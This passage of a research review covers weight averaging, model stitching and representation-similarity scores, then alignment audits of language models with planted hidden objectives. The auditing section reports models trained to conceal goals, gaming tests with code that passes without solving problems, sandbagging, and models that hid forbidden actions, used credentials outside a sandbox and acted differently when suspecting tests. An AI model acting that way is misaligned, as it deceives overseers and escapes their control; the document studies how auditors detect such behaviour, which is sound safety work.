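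Differences in unit order probably don't explain the barriers, because all the networks started from the same trained BERT. When Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods from *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head, they found no better order than the existing one, though they concede that a better one may exist.

However, a simpler measurement, the distance between two networks' weights, did about as well. It also produced strong clusters that predicted performance on the traps, and it doesn't require running the averaged networks. The ordinary barrier was a weaker predictor than the convexity gap. Networks fine-tuned from RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of a similar size but no clear clusters. Inferring from a barrier that two networks use different strategies therefore requires comparing it with the barriers between networks that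 behave alike.

Networks near the centre of a cluster moved further into it late in training, while some near the edge switched to the larger cluster. Juneja and colleagues suggest that barriers measured early might predict which strategy a network will end up with. They also found curved paths between the two clusters along which the ordinary loss stayed almost constant while performance on the traps got worse. Networks along a path without a barrier can therefore still behave differently on unusual inputs.

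### Networks that rely on a planted cue

The strategies in the BERT study arose by chance, but Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) created them deliberately in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They added a 3×3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, and the box's position revealed the class. Networks trained on these images mostly learned to use the box, while networks trained without it had to use the object. The researchers tested both kinds of network on images with the box, without it, with the box in a random place, and with the original box but a picture from a random class.

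They call two networks mechanistically similar if they ignore the same attributes of the input. A network ignores an attribute if changing it does not raise the loss:

L(original data) = average of L(data with the attribute changed).

This definition concerns behaviour on altered inputs, not the computation inside the network. By this definition, the ResNet-18s that used the box differed from those that did not. Lubana and colleagues found no straight path of low loss between them, even after reordering the units, but they easily found curved paths. They prove that some continuous path always exists if the networks have enough weights. They conjecture that two networks are mechanistically different if no straight path of low loss connects them after accounting for symmetries.

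Networks A and B show why this doesn't follow automatically. If pixels can be only black or white, A and B give the same output for every input, so the same changes to an input leave their outputs unaffected. But neither pairing of their units removes the barrier. This shows that a barrier can come from a difference in computation that doesn't affect the outputs for the chosen inputs. Because the pair was built by hand, it doesn't refute a conjecture about networks found by training.

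The absence of a barrier also doesn't show that two networks rely on the same cues, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an image has two cues, a and b, which both always equal the right answer. One network outputs a and the other outputs b. Averaging their weights gives a network that outputs 0.5a + 0.5b, which is also right, so there is no barrier even though the two networks rely on different parts of the image. Lubana and colleagues expect such cases mainly when the two cues are about equally complex.

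They then tested fine-tuning, which engineers often use to correct unwanted behaviour in a network. They took networks trained on images with the box and trained them for another 100 epochs (passes through the data) on images without it. With small or medium step sizes, the networks usually remained linearly connected to their earlier versions and still relied on the box when it was present. With large step sizes, a barrier appeared and the networks stopped relying on the box. The exception was networks for which the box had perfectly predicted the class in the original training. These had learned nothing about the objects, so even small steps had to change what they relied on.

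These results led to a method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), that creates a barrier between the new weights and the old ones. A second term in its loss pushes the average of the network's late activations for each class to be the same with and without the box. The table shows the test accuracy of ResNet-18s that were first trained on a set where 60% of images contained the box, then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without it.

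| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box | Box in random place | Box with random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium step size | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

A network that ignores the box should score about the same in the first three columns and about 10% in the last, where the label follows the box. CBFT comes close on all four, while ordinary fine-tuning looks fine only when tested without the box. Lubana and colleagues take this as further support for the link between barriers and mechanisms. The support is limited, because CBFT's second term directly trains the network to ignore the box. They report that both terms are needed for the best results.

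The paper also describes the networks produced by CBFT as completely insensitive to the cue, but the CIFAR-100 networks still used it. In that experiment, the cue was a box whose colour and position together revealed the class. After CBFT, accuracy was 65.0% with the box and 42.7% without it.

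## Joining layers from two networks, and scoring how alike they are

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when they compute the same function, because their units may be in a different order. Model stitching avoids this problem by joining the networks with a small trained layer, which can learn to reorder the units. An input passes through the early layers of one network (the sender), then the joining layer, then the late layers of the other (the receiver). If the combined network still answers correctly, the sender's activations contain information that the receiver's late layers can use.

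### The first joined networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, used stitching to test whether networks with different weights capture the same visual information. They kept the late layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and replaced its early layers with those of three networks of similar design. One was trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs) and one on both. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that each joined network misclassified. The original AlexNet misclassified 43%.

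| Layers replaced | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1 to 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 1 to 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 1 to 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 1 to 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The error was above 99% without a joining layer. With one, the first two layers were almost interchangeable, whatever data their network had been trained on, but using the fifth layer of the Places network raised the error by 22 points. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that early layers are generic and later ones are more specific to the task.

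### How stitching measures the cost of a join

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned the method into a general way to compare networks. They freeze both networks, train only the joining layer, and measure how much worse the joined network is than the receiver:

penalty = min over s of L(g ∘ s ∘ f) − L(receiver).

Here f stands for the sender's early layers, s for the joining layer, g for the receiver's late layers and L for the loss or error rate. A negative penalty means the sender's layers improved the receiver.

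The joining layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. In a convolutional network, it mixes the channels at each position, using the same weights everywhere, and can't move information from one position to another.

Suppose the receiver's early layers produce two numbers, a and b, and its late layers compute a + 2b. For an image with a = 3 and b = 2, the output is 7. Three example senders show what affects the penalty.

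- One sender produces (−b, a), which is the same pair rotated by 90 degrees. Fed directly into the late layers, (−2, 3) gives 4. A joining layer that turns (u, v) into (v, −u) restores (3, 2), so nothing is lost.
- Another produces only a. If b varies independently of a around an average of 0, the joining layer can do no better than fill in 0 for b. The answer is then 3, and the penalty is large.
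- The last produces (a, b, c). The joining layer discards c and the penalty is zero, even though the receiver's own early layers never computed c.

### Networks that join well

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They tested ResNets of several widths and depths, a small convolutional network and a vision transformer. Joining a pair at any layer they tried added at most about 3 percentage points of error. Networks trained on separate halves of the data gave similar results.

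The training method mattered little either. Self-supervised networks learn from images without labels, which are used only to train a simple classifier on top. When Bansal and colleagues joined such networks to an ordinary one on ImageNet, error rose by at most 5 points. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with poorer labels, such as "animal" and "object" instead of the ten classes, or with half of the labels random. The first half of each network's layers worked about as well in a standard network as the standard network's own first half, except when all the labels were random.

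Layers trained on more data could still be joined to a network trained on less, and they improved it. For example, early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. The middle layers benefited most from extra data, so Bansal and colleagues trained about half of the layers on just 5,000 images, froze them and trained the rest on the whole set. This network came within 2 or 3 points of one trained normally.

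As a control, they used an untrained network with random weights as the sender. The penalty was high for late layers but low for early ones. Since even an untrained early layer can join well, a good join there is weak evidence that two networks learned the same thing. This also applies to the early-layer results in Lenc and Vedaldi's experiment, which had no such control.

### Joining networks that use different cues

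Bansal and colleagues argue that successful networks learn similar representations, and that networks with very different ones would fail to join. The example with a and b suggests a problem. If b always equals a in the images used to train and test the joining layer, a sender that produces only a can join without loss, because the layer can copy a into the place of b.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu's *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025) created this situation using handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The receiver had learned to name digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, while one of the senders had learned to name the background colour and ignore the digit. They trained the joining layer on images in which each digit always had the same background colour. At all five positions they tried, the joined network scored higher than the receiver alone.

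The colour network might still have passed on the shape of the digit without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used images with a coloured background and no digit, and joined a colour network to one trained only on grey digits. The joined network was 100% accurate. The joining layer had learned to turn red, for example, into activations that made the receiver output "0". They then replaced the sender with ten random lists of numbers, one per class, with some noise added to each copy, and these also joined perfectly.

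The experiments without digits are less relevant to ordinary stitching, because the joining layer learned a task the receiver had never been trained on. Success also depended on where the input entered the receiver. When Smith and colleagues fed clusters of noise into a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy was below 5% if the noise entered before the first or second block, 96.6% before the third and 100% at later positions.

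Their most striking example joins an ImageNet network to one that recognises birds by their songs. On ten classes of photographs, the joined network scored 88.4%, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on its own task. It beat that baseline only when the join came just before the birdsong network's final layer, which is a linear classifier. A trained linear layer in front of that classifier can largely act as a new classifier. The result confirms that the ImageNet network separates photographs well but reveals very little about birdsong.

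Defenders of stitching can reply that it is meant only to measure functional compatibility, meaning whether one network's late layers work when given another's activations. *Model Stitching* (Smith and colleagues, 2023) discusses a version of this defence. It found that late layers of one network could often feed much earlier layers of another, but still treated the method as meaningful, on the grounds that representations that serve similar purposes encode similar information in some sense.

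The defence is sound for an engineer who wants to reuse layers, but it doesn't justify concluding that two networks rely on the same cues. The experiment with matching colours and digits follows Bansal and colleagues' procedure and is a counterexample to that conclusion.

### Stricter ways to train the joining layer

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, stitched together layers from the same network. Each layer should match itself best, but with ordinary stitching this held for only 64% of the blocks in ResNet-18s and 24% of those in small vision transformers. They suspect that a joining layer trained for accuracy produces activations that happen to lead to the right answer but are unlike any the receiver normally processes.

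Their alternative, direct matching, trains the joining layer to reproduce the receiver's own activations for the same image, without using the labels. With this method, every block matched itself best. But it also penalises differences that the receiver's late layers ignore.

Direct matching also fails to distinguish networks that rely on different cues. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on images with added pixels whose colour revealed the class. Both ordinary stitching and direct matching gave the two networks high similarity scores in the deep layers.

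Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore changed the images used to train the joining layer. For each training image, they started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the sender's activations at the join almost matched those for the original. They trained the joining layer to reproduce the receiver's response to these new images, and tested it on real images.

In the example where b always equals a, the receiver computes 6 for a real image with a = b = 2. The new images also have a = 2, but their b can be anything because the sender ignores it. If b averages 0, the receiver's answers average 2, and the joining layer learns to produce 2. The joined network then gives 2 instead of 6 on the real image, which reveals the difference.

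With this method, the measured similarity between the two CIFAR-10 networks quickly fell to chance in deeper layers. It fell less sharply for networks that differed only in their seed. That smaller fall is hard to interpret because the two networks may really ignore different things, or the receiver may respond erratically to images that started as noise. Athanasiadis and colleagues accept that nobody has an authoritative measure of functional similarity to check theirs against.

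### Scoring similarity without joining anything

Other methods compare two sets of activations without training a joining layer. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists among the most widely used, has three steps.

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and subtract each unit's average activation.
2. In each network, multiply the activations for every pair of inputs entry by entry and add up the products. This gives one table per network, K and L, of which inputs the network treats as alike.
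3. Compute the cosine between the two tables:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ · Lᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a network's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves it unchanged.

Procrustes distance treats each network's activations as a cloud of points, with one point per input. It rotates or reflects one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible, and adds up the squared distances that remain:

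distance = min over rotations R of |B − A · R|²,

where A and B hold the activations of the two networks. If both clouds are first centred and scaled to the same total size of 1, the distance lies between 0 and 2.

The three senders from the stitching example show how the measures differ. The table compares each sender with the receiver's own (a, b), assuming that a, b and c vary independently and by equal amounts.

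| Sender produces | Stitching | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−b, a) | No loss | 1 | 0 |
| a | Loss | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| (a, b, c) | No loss | 0.82 | 0.37 |

CKA and Procrustes distance both count the extra c as a difference. They are also symmetric, so swapping the sender and receiver doesn't change the score, even though joining the network with (a, b) as sender to the one with only a as receiver would work perfectly. Bansal and colleagues make both points in favour of stitching. In their experiments, CKA between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images was as low as 0 in places, even though the layers trained on more images improved the other network.

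### Testing the scores against function

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested the scores for sensitivity and specificity, the two parts of the first question in Steinhardt's call. It compared CKA and Procrustes distance with projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). PWCCA finds combinations of units in one network that rise and fall with combinations in the other, then averages their correlations, giving more weight to combinations that account for more of the activations.

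To test specificity, they used pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed, and assumed that corresponding layers should be similar. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. CKA did much better: the two layers 7 were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance could make this distinction only for layers of the same model that were four or five apart.

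In the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues removed information from BERT's last layer by deleting directions in activation space, starting with those along which the activations varied least. They then trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews using what remained. The probe was 80% accurate with nothing deleted, and guessing would give 50%. They counted a change as detected once the score showed a bigger difference than it did between two random seeds.

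| Score | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA misses these deletions because it multiplies activations together and then multiplies the products, so the directions with the most variation dominate the score. Suppose two units have the activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) on four inputs, and the correct answer depends only on the sign of the second unit. If the second unit is set to zero, a classifier can do no better than chance, yet CKA between the original and altered activations is 0.99.

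PWCCA has the opposite weakness. The correlations it averages don't change if one direction is stretched a hundredfold, so small directions that are mostly noise from the random seed can have a large effect on the score. Procrustes distance lies between the two.

### Whether a different seed matters

The assumption that seeds don't matter is questionable. Juneja and colleagues compared BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and some made far more errors than others on examples where shared words suggest the wrong answer. A score that ignores all differences between seeds would not reflect this.

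Ding and colleagues therefore tested the scores against measured behaviour instead of relying on the assumption. They chose the most accurate network or layer in a collection as a reference. For each of the others, they used the score to calculate its distance from the reference, measured how much worse it performed, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. A score does well if it places networks or layers that perform worse further from the reference.

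| What varied | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted directions | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Shared-word traps | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
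| Both training seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance because it came first in one of the six language tests and second in the other five. It averaged 0.58, slightly ahead of CKA at 0.56 and PWCCA at 0.54. On image networks, CKA did about as well as Procrustes distance.

The result for the traps is the most useful for an auditor. Ding and colleagues calculated the distances using only ordinary sentences, yet they partly predicted which networks would fail on the traps. But the reference for the calculation is the network that does best on the traps, so someone has to run that test first. As the last two rows show, none of the scores predicted much about how a network would handle antonyms or numbers when both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seeds varied. None predicted how image networks would handle corrupted photographs either, where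 the correlations were 0.06 and 0.04.

Balogh and Jelasity later tested the scores on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, with the networks in each group trained from different seeds. They checked how often a block's closest match in another network was the block at the same depth. Guessing would be right one time in eight for the ResNet-18s, which have eight blocks, and one time in twelve for the transformers, which have twelve.

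| Method | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| PWCCA | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Procrustes distance | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| CKA | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary stitching | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching (remaining distance) | 92.5% | 25.2% |

CKA easily won at matching layers between ResNets, while Procrustes distance, the 2021 favourite, was barely better than guessing. This is partly consistent with the earlier results, in which Procrustes distance struggled to tell nearby layers apart in BERT. A score matches layers better if it ignores differences caused by the random seed. CKA does this partly by ignoring directions with little variance, which is also why it missed the deletions. An auditor therefore has good reason to use CKA to find which layers correspond in ResNets, but a high CKA is poor evidence that a layer has no small but important changes.

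### Swapping activations between versions of one model

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version is easier than comparing two unrelated networks. The fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so its units are likely to stay in the same order, and a researcher can leave out the joining layer. Leaving it out also removes the risk that a trained layer makes the two networks seem more alike than they are.

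To swap activations, the researcher runs both versions on the same input, copies the activations of one layer from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and lets the base model finish. The result can be expressed as the share of the improvement that the swap recovers:

share = (score after swap − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score).

Suppose the base model solves 40% of a set of problems and the fine-tuned model solves 80%. If the base model solves 50% when given the fine-tuned model's activations at layer 9, and 70% when given those at layer 10, the swaps recover 0.25 and 0.75 of the improvement. Each swap includes everything that fine-tuning changed up to that layer, so the change in layer 10 adds half of the improvement.

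Bansal and colleagues made a similar comparison between stages of one training run, but used a joining layer. They took the late layers of a ResNet-18 after 80 passes through the data and joined them to early layers from the same run after 40, 80 or 160 passes. Using the early layers from 160 passes improved the network, so later training had refined those layers without making them incompatible with the older late layers.

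A small share is harder to interpret than a large one. The improvement may come from later layers, or the base model's late layers may be unable to use activations in a changed format, as in the network that failed when a constant in its first layer was reset. Feeding the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model's late layers helps to distinguish these cases. If this combination does well, most of the improvement comes from those late layers. If both combinations do badly, the early and late layers have changed together, and neither half accounts for the improvement alone.

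## Auditors with and without access to the inside of a model

An auditor often doesn't know whether there is anything to find in a model, whereas a researcher who swaps activations between two versions of a model already knows which behaviour to explain. Researchers use auditing games to test whether internal measurements help with the auditor's harder job. They plant a behaviour in a language model, much as Casper and colleagues planted triggers in an image classifier, and ask auditors to find it. If auditors who can read activations or search the training data succeed more often than those who can only converse with the model, the extra access has some practical value.

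### A hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever reward models rate highly and to keep this objective secret. A reward model is a separate network that scores a language model's answers during training, and a high score doesn't necessarily mean the answer helps the user. Four teams of people who didn't know the objective investigated the model. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

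According to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025), the test had two strengths. The model could state its objective but normally did not, and its bad behaviour followed from the objective without direct training. The test's weakness was that the researchers had planted the objective through documents that more or less spelled it out. An auditor who finds one of these documents, or gets the model to repeat what they say, immediately understands most of what is going on.

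It is hard to credit the three successes to any one kind of access. An auditor could search the training data for the documents, get the model to recite them in conversation, or notice internal features related to reward models. If a team can both search the data and read the activations, its success doesn't show which it needed.

Four teams are also too few for a comparison. Suppose the three winning teams had some kind of access that the losing team lacked. Even if that access made no difference, the team without it would be the one to fail a quarter of the time.

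The game therefore shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but it provides little evidence about the value of internal features on their own. It is also an unusually easy case for searching the training data. If a model learns an objective from many examples and no text describes it, a search cannot find a document that states the objective.

### Repeating the audit with AI agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it many times from the same starting point. An agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.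 More attempts alone could account for this increase, since four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time.

Anthropic could also add or remove tools and compare the results. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training texts by meaning, improved the agents' performance most. In one investigation, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model's behaviour.

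This is better evidence for internal access than the human game, though it comes from the same model and the same revealing documents. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on this one game. The agents sometimes struggled in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps them might not help a human auditor. In a comment on Marks's post, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that a tool could help an agent a lot by saving it effort, but help people only marginally, because they could try harder.

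### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that with only a handful of test models, nobody can tell whether a successful tool is good at auditing or just suited to how those models were built. AuditBench therefore provides 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, that Sheshadri and colleagues trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

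The researchers made four versions of the model for each behaviour. They trained two on example conversations and two on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained all four not to confess, using a weaker method for one version in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, all of which included ordinary chat.

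Some tools only changed how the agent prompted the model. The agent could write the first words of the model's reply (prefilling), or have the model write the user's next message or continue a plain text. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all.

Five tools used the model's internals. One showed features from a sparse autoencoder. The logit lens converted the activations of an intermediate layer into the tokens they would predict. An activation oracle, a language model trained to interpret another model's activations, described them in words. The last two steered the model by adding a direction to its activations while it answered. One direction came from the difference between honest and dishonest responses, and the other from prompts that had drawn out confessions.

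| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user messages or text continuation | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user messages | 53.2% |
| Assisted text continuation | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering (uses internals) | 22.3% |

None of the internal tools did as well as the three assisted ones. Whether they helped at all depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

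| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with the five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

These changes nearly cancel out. Honesty steering lowered success on all four types of model, which pulls the average down, while the other four internal tools raised success by about 3 points overall. Activation oracles and confession-based steering did best, and the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

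The first table does not compare conversation and internal access fairly, because the two kinds of tool used different prompts. The prompting tools had a helper that supplied varied prompts, while the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle all read activations from 50 generic ones. Without the helper, the prompting tools were no better than ordinary chat, so most of their advantage came from the varied prompts. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and generic prompts may never have triggered it. No internal tool helped to find it, while assisted user messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with weaker training against confession. It would be fairer to read the activations while the model answers the helper's prompts.

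Assisted text continuation, which prompts a model to continue a text, had the highest score. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two types of model trained on documents. Those documents described the planted behaviour, so this result may also have the same weakness as the original audit. On the models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

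AuditBench also doesn't penalise false alarms. Every model has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses don't count against the auditor if the tenth is right. By contrast, a blind test of a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit included two harmless models and three trained to sabotage work, so the auditor could also accuse a harmless model.

### Why useful evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between how well a tool performs on its own and how much it helps an investigator. While developing the tools, they checked whether the output gave information about the behaviour they had planted. This check is easier than an audit because whoever judges the output already knows what to look for.

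One model's planted behaviour was to answer impossible programming problems with code that passes the specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is clearly relevant to anyone who already knows the planted behaviour. The agents saw this feature but asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Marks similarly says that in audits generally, almost all the work is in forming the right hypothesis, and testing it is then relatively easy.

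Sometimes a hint from an internal tool is enough for an auditor to find a hidden behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In the version trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and regulation, and in 14 with activation oracles. Assisted prefilling and assisted text continuation, which don't require access to the model's internals, raised this to 15, so the internal tools were useful here but not necessary.

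Agents also neglected tools that could have helped them. In two thirds of the attempts where text continuation without a helper was available, they never used it. Other tools misled them. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating these.

Useful evidence can lead an auditing agent to skip more effective work. Petri, an automated auditor, holds long conversations with a model and summarises the most worrying ones. Agents given these summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 to 37 with the summaries. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone.

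Fabien Roger, another commenter on Marks's post, thinks that small improvements in an agent's score matter much less than finding a tool that obviously solves a case where existing methods fail. By that standard, the average effect of the internal tools in AuditBench is unimpressive. However, a tool with an unimpressive average could still work very well on a few behaviours, and Roger expects successful tools to follow that pattern.

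### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

Testing on planted behaviours can make internal tools look better than they are. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and keeps only the dominant direction of the change. This isolates the planted behaviour, which suggests that fine-tuning concentrates it in a small part of the weight change. A behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

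An internal tool can also fail on a test model because the training that planted a behaviour damaged the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour can cause such damage. In 19 small models with harmless quirks, the logit lens tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). Two of the models showed the same planted behaviour about 71% of the time, but one had started to repeat itself in ordinary conversations, and the logit lens produced fewer quirk-related words with that model.

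To reduce the damage, Wang and colleagues averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Giving the original weights a larger share preserves more of the original model but weakens the planted behaviour. They also planted biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. Again, an agent's success at discovering the bias varied with how well the model had kept its other abilities. These correlations don't establish that the damage caused the failures.

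Greenblatt's larger concern is that conversation works well on current models because they are bad at keeping secrets. He doesn't expect it to work on the models that worry him most. If he is right, conversational tools could lose their lead in AuditBench even if internal tools don't improve. Conversation already wasn't enough in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors could not identify the underperforming models from inputs and outputs alone.

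Marks suggests also testing auditors on flaws that nobody planted. For example, an agent could examine the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users, to see whether the agent finds the same problem users did. This test would be more realistic, but the agent might find a real flaw that users had missed, and the researchers would have no list of correct answers to check it against.

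### Internal measurements before a release

Developers already use internal measurements in the system cards they publish with new models. In its 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experimenting with sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles and attribution graphs as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Attribution graphs trace how internal features affect one another and the output.

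According to the commentator kenhuangus, the card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early versions of the model occasionally took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Anthropic examined the activations and found that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary, the features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features affected the output.

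This supports the view that the model was not just making an innocent mistake. But the problem was already visible in the model's behaviour, so the finding doesn't show that the features would have led an auditor to it. To be useful as an alarm, the features would need to be extremely specific. If they were active in 1% of ordinary interactions, they would produce at least 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

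More recent releases still rely heavily on behavioural tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company therefore combines interpretability research with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.
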